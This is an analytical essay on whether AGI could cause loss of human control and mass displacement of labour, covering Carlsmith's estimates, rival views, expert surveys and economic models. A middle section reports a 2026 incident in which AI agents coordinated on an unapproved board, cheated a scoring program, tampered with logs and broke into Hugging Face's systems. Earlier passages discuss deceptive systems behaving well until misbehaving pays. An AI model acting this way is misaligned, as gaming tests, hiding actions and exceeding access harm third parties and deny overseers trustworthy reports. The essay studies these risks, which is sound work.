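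Companies now spend heavily on AI agents that plan and act, which bears on the top two rows. A reader who treats both rows as certain gets 9.9% by multiplying the remaining figures, close to Carlsmith's revised estimate. That reader would need to be fairly confident that APS systems are coming, but not that today's systems already meet the full definition.

The row on the difficulty of building safe systems covers much of the technical argument. With current methods, developers search for a system that does well on some measurable test, without directly choosing or fully understanding its objectives. The system might also pretend to be better aligned than it is. Carlsmith nonetheless thinks that training hard against visible power-seeking may help a lot, that deception requires rather specific incentives, and that ordinary testing would reveal many problems early. A system also only has to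 behave well in the situations it actually encounters, which developers can partly control.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to a closely related set of claims that separate having the wrong goals from seeking power. The distinction is useful because a program can have the wrong goal without seeking power, as when one playing a boat-racing game circles for points instead of finishing the race.

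A trillion dollars of damage would fall far short of ending human power. Carlsmith equates the sum to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, a loss that people and their governments survived. He expects failures along the way to prompt recalls, new laws and perhaps treaties. Countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and scientists have avoided human cloning largely for ethical reasons.

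Such corrections could still fail. Capabilities might grow too quickly for anyone to learn from early failures. If safe systems cost more or do less, cautious companies may fall behind reckless ones. A misaligned system might also behave well long after its release, because misbehaving isn't yet worth the risk of being caught.

Carlsmith leaves some room to doubt the last premise, which seems almost self-evident, because the systems that took over might create a future of some value. He objects to people losing power by accident, but thinks that sharing power with AI systems may one day be right, provided that people choose it knowingly.

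Splitting an argument into many steps can make its conclusion seem less likely than it is. Someone who never puts a step above 90% can't get more than 53% from six steps or 35% from ten, however strong the case. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they estimate the later ones. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, a good deal of safety work has failed, and that should raise the probability of what comes next. Carlsmith tried a version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, although he had grown used to his earlier figures by then. He also points to biases that could make his estimate too high. The people he talks to most are heavily selected for worrying about AI, and he suspects that visions of the future this specific usually turn out wrong.

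### Near-certain catastrophe or a normal technology

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put the danger far higher. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that everyone will die if developers build superhuman AI with present methods. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) summarises their reasons. Nothing limits machines to human-level ability. The goals developers specify in training will stop mattering once a system can rewrite itself. Engineers grow neural networks instead of designing them, so they can't inspect what a network is planning.

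Part of the gap between them and Carlsmith is only apparent, because his 5% accounts for the chance that nobody builds the systems by 2070. If APS systems are possible and the incentives to build them are strong, his figures give about 10%. Yudkowsky and Soares are also talking about superhuman AI, which is more formidable than a system that excels at a few powerful tasks. The remaining disagreement is large and mostly about whether people would get a second chance. Carlsmith expects failures of growing severity that people can contain and learn from. Yudkowsky and Soares think that methods that work on weak systems could fail on the first one strong enough to defeat humanity, and that nobody would then be left to fix them.

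That is a good reason to be extremely careful with the first such system, but it doesn't make failure nearly certain. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion also depends on the premise that present training almost never produces goals people could live with, and it is hard to see how evidence from today's weaker systems could establish that.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, take nearly the opposite view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that people should worry about how much power a system has, and that people decide how much it gets. Hospitals, banks and regulators let new technology into risky settings slowly. A system liable to misinterpret its instructions disastrously would first misinterpret them in small jobs, and nobody would then put it in charge of a power grid. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on audits, monitoring,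 restricted access and fail-safes, so that safety doesn't depend on getting a model's goals exactly right.

This is a convincing account of how most organisations behave. It works less well for a deceptive system, which would do the small jobs properly until it had more to gain by misbehaving. Competition could also lead companies to cut the trials short. And slow adoption offers little protection against a system that breaks into other people's computers while its developer is still testing it, as happened in July 2026.

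### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure the hacking skill of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents used a message board nobody had approved to coordinate an attack, over several days, on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July, all in separate sandboxes. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. About 700 agents took part in the hacking itself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could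 kill us all?* (2026).

The investigators came from outside OpenAI, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises, which isn't long for an incident of this size. OpenAI could redact their report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cuts they point out.

The attack shows that serious unwanted conduct happens in real systems, and that large numbers of agents can cooperate in it. It also looks a lot like instrumental convergence on a small scale. On the simplest reading, the agents were trying very hard to do well on a test, and they cooperated, hid what they were doing and gained access to somebody else's computers because these things helped. This explanation doesn't require them to have resented their supervisors.

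The episode does not show that the agents wanted to take over or were able to. Their efforts centred on a scoring program, and the damage was far below a trillion dollars. Three outsiders were later able to study the agents' actions at OpenAI's offices, which would be unlikely after a takeover. In Carlsmith's terms, the episode should raise the probability that developers will build systems that seek power in unintended ways. It is weaker evidence about whether such conduct could grow until it disempowered everyone.

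No one knows how much further agents like these would go. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks inquiries into such incidents should establish, among other things, whether the agents took active steps to deceive people and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also wants investigators to look for training runs that reinforced the behaviour and to check whether the developer's fixes would remove its cause. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

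In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last. Carlsmith expected warnings of about this kind, so the attack fits his picture of gradual correction, as long as somebody corrects the cause. Training agents against the visible behaviour might stop it or might make them better at hiding it, and a simple test wouldn't show which had happened.

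### What the experts' estimates are worth

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and other insiders began to give figures for the risk. The Los Angeles Times reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10% within the next decade. (The newspaper's summary of the article has "this decade", which would be less than half as long.) *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes some higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, with no timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

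Others avoided percentages or hedged them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), told Canada's House of Commons in March that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not unreasonable, though he also said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

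All of these people chose to speak up, so their figures can't show what the field as a whole thinks. Surveys come closer. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest in a series of surveys the group began in 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote in December 2024 to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. In its general question, the group asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

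A year earlier the median had been 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median then doubled, while the mean rose only slightly. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of them change their answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a more precise event. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), its panel of AI experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They answered in May and June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, and the medians depend heavily on how fast AI develops:

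| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: matches or beats the best people at cognitive and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

AI Impacts and the institute both arrive at 10%, but this is a coincidence, because the two figures cover different outcomes and neither measures loss of control alone. A future in which everyone lives comfortably under machines that nobody can switch off might count toward AI Impacts' figure, but would not count toward the institute's. If a terrorist killed a billion people with an AI-designed virus and humanity recovered, only the institute's figure would include it.

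Experts give much higher probabilities when catastrophe is defined more loosely. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks and gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome by 2030. "Catastrophic" there could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. The institute's experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. A headline about "catastrophic risk from AI" could refer to any of these.

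The wording of a question greatly affects the answers, even among the same respondents. In the AI Impacts survey of 2024, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The two outcomes are nearly the same, and AI Impacts couldn't fully explain the 56-year gap. Such a large shift is a good reason not to rely heavily on the respondents' answers about extinction.

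Survey results also depend on who replies. AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few researchers from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field's potential. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, organisers asked the audience a similar question before the event started, and the mean answer was 50.5%. AI Impacts defends its methods in an *FAQ*, and its survey is certainly a better guide than that audience poll. But no sampling method can fix the main problem, which is that nobody has a record of success at predicting this sort of event. There are no past losses of control over superintelligence from which to calculate a frequency, and the respondents have often read the same few arguments,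 so their answers provide much less evidence than the same number of independent observations would.

The estimates show that worry about losing control extends beyond a few people at the companies, and they make it hard to treat the risk as negligible. But they aren't evidence that researchers agree on what to do. When AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

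## Would it displace human labour?

Machines could take over most paid work while staying fully under human control, so someone who doubts that people would lose control of AGI may still object to its effect on jobs. Aguirre thinks the large technology companies see AGI as a way to replace workers outright, and hope to capture a good part of the world's output of about $100 trillion a year by cutting out the cost of labour. That companies hope for this doesn't mean it would happen. Critics assume that demand for human work would fall. Whether it would is an economic question, separate from whether losing work would be bad for people.

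"Displacement" can mean several things that need not happen together. An occupation is exposed to AI if AI could do many of its tasks or speed them up, but exposure doesn't imply job losses. If software drafts let translators work three times as fast, and lower prices bring in three times as many documents, their agency needs as many translators as before. Wages can fall without anyone losing a job, because people may accept less pay to keep working. Labour's share of income, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, can fall even while wages rise. For example, if output doubles and total wages rise by half, a labour share of 60% drops to 45%.

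The main economic models of AGI predict wages and labour's share of income. They assume that everyone who wants work finds it at some wage, so a "collapse" means very low pay rather than unemployment. Most of the evidence so far concerns jobs for young people.

### Why automation has usually raised wages

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a certain level of complexity, which rises as computing improves. The tasks are complements, so doing much more of one is of limited use without more of the others.

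New jobs protect workers only if they include tasks that machines still can't do, and a new job can consist of old tasks. Korinek and Suh give the example of prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems. It combines tasks people did long before, such as reading a text and judging whether it is good enough.

Suppose that one unit of output takes 100 hours of work, spread evenly over ten tasks, so an economy with 1,000 hours of work available makes 10 units. Machines then take over nine of the tasks at no cost. Each unit now needs only 10 hours of human work, and the same 1,000 hours produce 100 units. Output has risen tenfold but can't rise further, because people still have to do the tenth task for every unit. Since their work is the only scarce input and the machines cost nothing, workers receive all the income, and their hourly pay also rises tenfold.

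The limit is exactly tenfold only if producers need the tasks in fixed proportions. If they can make do with less of the human task by using more of the others, output can rise further. In Korinek and Suh's model, unlimited machinery would multiply the wage by

(1 − Φ)^(1/(σ − 1)),

where Φ (phi) is the share of tasks that machines can do and σ (sigma) measures how easily one task can stand in for another. With Φ at 0.9 the multiple is 10 when σ is close to zero, but 100 when σ is 0.5, the value they use in their simulations.

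Real machines cost money, which can reverse that result. Each time machines become able to do another task, producers have to spread the existing machinery over more tasks, while the people who used to do that task crowd into the remaining ones. Korinek and Suh find that, with a fixed stock of capital, wages first rise with automation and then fall. One of their illustrations assumes an economy with ten times as much capital as labour and tasks that are hard to substitute for one another. Wages rise until machines can do about 80% of the tasks, then drop steeply from about 83%, losing about 85% of their value.

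Investment has the opposite effect, because extra machinery makes the remaining human tasks scarce again. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes a race between automation and capital accumulation, in which wages can fall even if some tasks always remain for people. Labour stays scarce only while the ratio of capital to labour exceeds Φ/(1 − Φ), where Φ is the share of tasks machines can do and one unit of capital can do one person's work. This threshold is one unit of capital per worker when machines can do half the tasks, 9 when they can do 90% and 99 when they can do 99%.

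Korinek and Suh think that rich economies have been on the favourable side of this line for the past 200 years. Automation raised output, people saved part of the gain and invested it, and there was always plenty of work that only people could do. This explains why wages rose on average, but it doesn't mean that every weaver or typesetter gained.

### If machines could do every task

In the example above, suppose that machines learn the tenth task too, and that the computing needed to replace an hour of human work costs $2. No employer will then pay a person more than $2 an hour. Someone who used to earn $30 must accept $2 or lose the work to a machine, however much the economy produces. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) describes this as people and machines switching from complements to substitutes. Once machines can do every essential task, people find work only if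 they can compete with machines on price.

Korinek and Suh simulate four possible futures:

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never all of them | They rise along with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
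| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share quickly, with a long tail left to people | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With the simulations' starting values, wages collapse by nearly two-thirds. In the two AGI scenarios, they then stay at that level while output grows by 18% a year.

The machines in these AGI scenarios can do everything that people can do. AGI usually means something less capable, which could still leave plumbing and some of the hardest thinking to humans. The bout of automation scenario is closer to that usual meaning. It is more hopeful, but nine years is a long time to wait for wages to recover, and they recover only if machines still can't do the remaining tasks.

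Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers can in principle do all work, given enough computing power. He distinguishes two kinds of work. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy or advancing science, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work, which might include hospitality and the arts, doesn't have to. Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, because the computing power is worth more elsewhere. But nobody in either kind of work can earn more than the cost of the computing power that would replace them. As computing power grows without limit, so does output, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

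People would still have jobs because of comparative advantage, but it doesn't ensure that those jobs would pay well. A rich country that is better at everything still gains by trading with a poor one, so people could specialise in whatever they do least badly. Restrepo replies that trade works differently when one partner is big enough to do everything for itself. The machine economy would do some of the same work as people, and its costs would set the price of that work.

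### Whether workers as a group would lose

Despite all this, Restrepo argues that total wages after AGI would be at least as high as before. In his thought experiment, a small group of workers moves to a zone without AGI, where they could earn their old wages by producing things as they did before AGI existed. If the AGI economy paid them less, moving them would raise total output, which can't happen in a competitive economy that already uses its resources efficiently.

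Restrepo's guarantee seems to contradict both the $2 wage and Korinek and Suh's collapse. It is compatible with the $2 wage if prices fall far enough, since $2 buys what $30 used to buy once everything costs a fifteenth as much. The conflict with Korinek and Suh mostly disappears because the two results use different baselines. Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy that has no computing power at all. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, full automation leaves workers with what they would have earned if machines could do nothing, but wages collapse to that level from the much higher one workers earned when machines did some of the work and people were needed for the rest. Restrepo's guarantee therefore offers little reassurance to today's workers, whose pay already reflects a great deal of machinery.

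The guarantee also depends on computing power and human skill being the only scarce resources. People in a zone without AGI would need land, energy and minerals, and would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, thinks the possible loss is limited, partly because AGI would help to expand the supply of these resources. Korinek and Suh's results are more pessimistic. When they add a resource in fixed supply that receives a tenth of income, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even with business-as-usual automation. Much therefore depends on whether the AGI economy would run short of natural resources, which nobody can know yet.

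How quickly wages changed would depend on what limited automation. If computing power is the constraint, Restrepo finds that machines take over gradually and total wages rise as they do. If software is the constraint and computing is plentiful, firms adopt each breakthrough at once, and workers can suddenly lose much of their pay when machines learn the last task those workers could do. His figures suggest that computing would be scarce at first. He puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10^21 operations a second and that of a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18, so the computers equal between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. However, the brain may be a poor guide to how much computing automation needs, because machines need far less computation than people do for some tasks. Korinek and Suh give the example of arithmetic, where a computer needs one operation and a brain probably uses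 the equivalent of billions.

People could also choose to reserve some jobs for humans. Korinek and Suh suggest priests and judges, and find that reserving enough jobs of this kind would keep labour scarce and wages growing even if machines could do them. Restrepo doubts that a preference for human workers would last, arguing that few parents would refuse a sick child a much better diagnosis because a machine made it. This is convincing for medicine but less so for a funeral or a criminal trial, where people may care who does the job as well as how well it is done.

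### A small forecast and the record since

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, forecast in 2024 that AI would have only a small effect on the economy. Fortune (2026) reports that his models still give far lower productivity estimates than those of Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford. A model that divides the economy into tasks easily gives small estimates if AI takes over few of them. For example, if those tasks make up 5% of an economy's costs and AI does them 30% more cheaply, the saving is 1.5%. Growiec and Prettner accept that AI's potential can look limited in such models, but say that the reasoning fails once AI does research or can do every task. A forecast of small effects in the near future is therefore compatible with a later collapse in wages.

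So far, overall employment has been closer to Acemoglu's forecast than to the AGI scenarios. Companies were slow to adopt AI. According to Employ America, a research group, only 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release, that they used AI. Surveys have since found widespread use but little effect on employment. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found little change in earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT came out.

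Young people may be an exception. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a shortfall of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no such gap.

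Employment of young people fell mostly because firms hired fewer of them rather than dismissing more. The declines were largest where people use AI to do tasks outright, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly helps workers. Base pay has hardly changed, although a study by Azar and colleagues found that starting pay for junior posts fell by 6.3% in firms exposed to AI.

The sample is large but not representative. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the figures each month, covers 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million people in November 2022. Only 7.4% of them were aged 22 to 25, so a wide gap in this group barely affects total employment. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they control for education, it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and some of the trends began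 before AI was in wide use.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that many studies have confused AI's effect on junior hiring with that of remote work. The same desk jobs are exposed to both, and the two exposure measures have a rank correlation of 0.77 across occupations. Remote work could itself reduce junior hiring, because beginners are harder to supervise from a distance and learn more slowly.

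The data cover 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When each is analysed separately, high exposure to either AI or remote work predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When both are analysed together, the effect of remote work remains, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and often can't be told apart from zero. Compared with carpenters, remote work moved about one in 20 new hires of financial analysts from junior to senior. Firms and regions that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired fewer juniors, which makes the result more convincing than exposure scores alone would.

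OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports a New York Fed analysis in which remote work helped explain rising unemployment among young graduates, but AI did not. Temple University (2026) describes a working paper by Joshua Mask that finds no consistent negative effects in occupations exposed to AI. Harvard economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. AI therefore can't have started the decline, but it could have prolonged it.

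Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found remains when they control for exposure to remote work, and that it kept widening until mid-2026. Both teams may be largely right, because they measure different things over different periods. Lambert and Schindler study the mix of junior and senior hires up to 2025, and say their results don't rule out strong effects of AI on labour markets. Brynjolfsson's team counts young employees over a longer period. With its fullest set of controls, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and the team attributes earlier declines mostly to causes other than AI. Remote work may have caused much of the early shift, while AI may have caused a growing part of the later one.

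General weakness in the job market also makes AI's effect harder to identify. Unemployment among recent American graduates reached 5.6% in 2026, and *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that 42% of them were underemployed. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is unlikely to be the main cause, since unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who are less exposed to it. This is a good reason not to blame AI for the overall rise, but it doesn't explain the Stanford gap, which compares young workers with other young workers. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), which uses data up to October 2026, argues that job losses show up before job creation. If so, the early figures make the net effect look worse than it will be.

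### Why these figures can't settle what AGI would do

Today's AI systems still leave bottleneck tasks to people. The Stanford researchers find that young workers have lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, while employment of experienced workers has grown in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. This is roughly what the task model predicts under partial automation, where machines take over some tasks and the remaining ones become more valuable. An AGI that could also do what experienced workers do would remove the reason for their advantage.

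For the same reason, good news about jobs today is weak evidence against the critics' premise. In Korinek and Suh's illustration, wages are still rising when machines can do 80% of the tasks, so an economy heading for a collapse could look the same for years as one heading for lasting prosperity. The gap among young workers is equally weak evidence for the premise, because a technology that only ever replaced beginners' tasks could also produce it.

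If AI learned the tasks it can't yet do in an occupation, and experienced workers' pay there began to fall while output kept growing, that would be much stronger evidence that full automation was starting than a shortage of junior posts is.

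## Would mass displacement be a harm?

Suppose AGI displaced most workers, so that hardly anyone could live on what their labour would earn. That wouldn't automatically be bad, since a person who retires on a good pension also stops earning a wage. It would be a harm if it took away things that people now get through work and left them no other way to get them. The most important of these things are income, a sense of purpose and standing, and political power.

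### Lost income

When machines do the work, the income goes to whoever owns the machines and the resources they need to run. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on the economics of AGI, expect the winners to be AI companies, makers of chips and robots, energy companies and landowners. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a more extreme tail risk in which a few companies, mainly in the United States and China, absorb much of the world economy. This scenario depends on rivals finding it hard to catch up with the best models. If catching up were easy, competition would lower the price of AI and customers would get more of the gain, though landowners could still charge rent.

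A government could tax companies, land or computing power and pay everyone a universal basic income, a regular sum with no conditions. If world output is about $100 trillion a year, a fifth of it shared among 8 billion people comes to $2,500 each a year. That would transform life in the poorest countries but wouldn't cover the rent in the richest. If AGI raised output tenfold, the same share would come to $25,000. So if AGI produces the growth its supporters expect, there should be enough for everyone.

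Collecting the money could be harder. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, so governments that now rely on taxing wages and spending would have to rebuild their tax systems. A government that taxed its AI companies heavily might also fall behind one that didn't. And Carvalho doubts that the rich would support a basic income once they no longer needed workers. He points out that the advanced economies built their welfare states to head off socialist revolution.

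Governments could instead own part of the AI economy on their citizens' behalf. Norway does something similar with its oil money. Its state investment fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, so paying out 3% a year would give each Norwegian about $9,000. A government that wanted to do this with AI companies would do better to buy early, because the shares will cost more once investors expect machines to take over most work. Private promises to share profits look less dependable. OpenAI's original structure would have passed profits above a cap on to the world, but Drago and Laine reported in 2025 that the company was removing the cap.

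Countries without AI companies are a much harder case. Take a country that earns $10 billion a year by answering telephone calls for foreign firms. When AI takes over the calls, the savings go to those firms, their customers and an AI developer abroad, and the country's government can't tax any of them. It could tax the AI services that its own residents buy, but they would have less to spend. Unless it had something else to tax, such as copper mines or good farmland, it would depend on transfers from foreign governments, whose voters have no particular reason to insist on them. It might not be able to bargain either. Carvalho thinks AI companies could punish a whole country by cutting off its access. Such a country would benefit from cheap medical advice and teaching from AI, but it would still need money to import food.

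### Lost purpose and standing

Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, argues that people should welcome and hasten the end of paid work. He thinks work is bad for most people most of the time, including many who enjoy their jobs, and his reasons include unequal pay and the perils of working through online platforms. Gheaus and Herzog defend work in *The goods of work (other than money!)*, but they too list bad things about jobs, including damage to health, lack of free time and oppressive hierarchies.

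But Danaher thinks automation outside work threatens people by blocking achievement, making the world harder to understand, capturing their attention, manipulating them and turning them into passive recipients of well-being. An AGI that could do most jobs could also write the amateur historian's book and run the village fête. So someone could accept Danaher's case against work and still find AGI alarming for the reasons he gives.

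He considers two responses. People could merge with machines to stay relevant, but according to the Dublin Review of Books, he rejects this because it would make them too dependent on technology and still require a life of work. He prefers a retreat into virtual worlds, where people could set their own challenges. In *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, he even finds something to learn from the hikikomori, people in Japan who withdraw from society, though he says he doesn't want to trivialise what many regard as a serious mental health condition.

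Gheaus and Herzog identify four goods that work provides besides money: excellence at something difficult, contribution to society, community with colleagues, and recognition. A job can provide some of these without the others. A gravedigger, for example, contributes a great deal but may have no community at work. A banker before the 2008 crash could have had skill, colleagues and prestige without doing anyone much good.

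They tie these goods to paid work mainly because most people have to work for a living and have little time left to find them elsewhere. People with a basic income and no job would have that time. Excellence would probably survive, since chess players still train hard even though computers easily beat them. Community could survive too, in clubs and local politics. Contribution is more vulnerable because it requires that someone benefit from what a person does. *Good Work*, an article that builds on Gheaus and Herzog's account, treats caring about other people's good as central to what makes work valuable. If a machine would have done the job better, the satisfaction of helping may not last. People would still need friends and parents, but not everyone is good at filling those roles.

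The philosopher Jean-Philippe Deranty, who defends work more directly, told Farsight in *Why We Shouldn't Wish Work Away* that it helps to bind communities together. In *The case for work* (2024), he argues that it is a mistake to reject work because of how employers organise it today. This is a good reply to the complaint about bad jobs, because jobs could be improved, but it doesn't show that only paid work could hold a community together.

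Social standing depends partly on comparison. Noema's *The Quest For Contributive Justice* describes Michael Sandel's view that much of today's populist anger comes from working people's sense that prestige goes to those who manage money instead of those who produce valuable goods. Carvalho gives the example of the samurai, whose swordsmanship stopped mattering once conscripts had modern rifles. In both cases, some people lost standing while others gained it. If nearly everyone lost their job, unemployment might carry much less shame, although the owners of the machines could still look down on the rest.

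Studies of unemployment can test whether people who lose their jobs become unhappier than the lost pay explains. Any extra unhappiness wouldn't show what a world without jobs would be like, because unemployed people today live among people who work and expect them to look for work. Retirement may be a better comparison in some ways, since it carries little shame and usually comes with an income, but retired people have usually expected to stop working and can look back on decades of being useful. Unemployment studies therefore probably exaggerate the harm of mass displacement, while retirement studies probably understate it. Neither can show how a twenty-year-old would cope with never expecting anyone to need their work.

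### Lost political power

People with a good income and plenty to do could still find that governments and companies no longer had to take much notice of them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without a coup or a disobedient machine. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
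2. People keep these systems on their side partly by deliberate means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thought, people lose influence of both kinds. A strike by workers whom nobody needs achieves nothing.
4. Some systems already reward things that are bad for people, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
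5. The damage spreads. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and persuasion, win laws that suit them and make more money.
6. If all these systems drift in the same direction, people may permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events. That would be an existential catastrophe, and might end in extinction.

The state illustrates the second step. Governments have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need gave governments reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Governments also rely on most people to obey the law willingly and on officials to carry out orders, which officials sometimes refuse to do. Replacing officials and soldiers with machines would also make it easier to seize power. If most revenue came from AI companies, a government would lose less by neglecting schools or cutting back civil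 liberties.

Competition makes it hard to resist handing decisions to AI. A firm that insists on human managers may lose to one that lets AI decide, and a state may lose to a rival in the same way. People might not see much wrong at first, because the economy would be growing and public services might improve. Each AI system could be doing exactly what its owner asked.

The argument also complicates the obvious remedy for lost income, which is to pay everyone a basic income out of AI profits. People would rely on payments from a government that no longer depended on taxing their work, so they would be protected only as long as it remained willing to pay.

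### The comparison with oil states

Laine had made a related argument in an earlier post, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, and added a note complaining that many readers thought it was mainly about inequality between people. He was more worried that society would have less incentive to care about people at all. In their joint essays, Drago and Laine compare a future AGI economy to a rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing its citizens' work. Such states often neglect ordinary people, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AGI to bring an "intelligence curse" for the same reason.

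Some of their evidence is weak. They cite the poverty of the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has $24 trillion worth of minerals, but those minerals are still in the ground and so haven't made its rulers independent of anyone. In the passage they quote, the World Bank attributes the country's poverty to conflict, instability and authoritarian rule.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better test. Both have had autocratic rulers and were desperately poor in the 1970s, and between 1995 and 2014 each took in slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the figure for infants fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty. So resource money doesn't always lead a government to neglect its people. Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political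 scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who attribute Oman's generosity to the threat of revolt. If Eibl and Hertog are right, Oman supports the idea that rulers look after people whose consent they need. Drago and Laine argue that surveillance and cheap armed drones could remove even that threat.

Norway is the usual counterexample. It is rich, democratic and generous, but it had been a stable democracy since 1905, well before it discovered oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that already had relatively strong democracies did not. This finding is encouraging for the United States and Europe, but not for China.

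But the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians to pay taxes, teach and nurse, and oil provides only about 30% of its revenue, against 75% in Saudi Arabia. With AGI, a state might not need its people for any of these things. AGI also wouldn't run out as oil does, so a government would have less reason to develop its people's skills for later. The oil comparison therefore supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument about the direction of change, but it can't show how far a long-established democracy would decline.

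### Whether votes, law and property would hold

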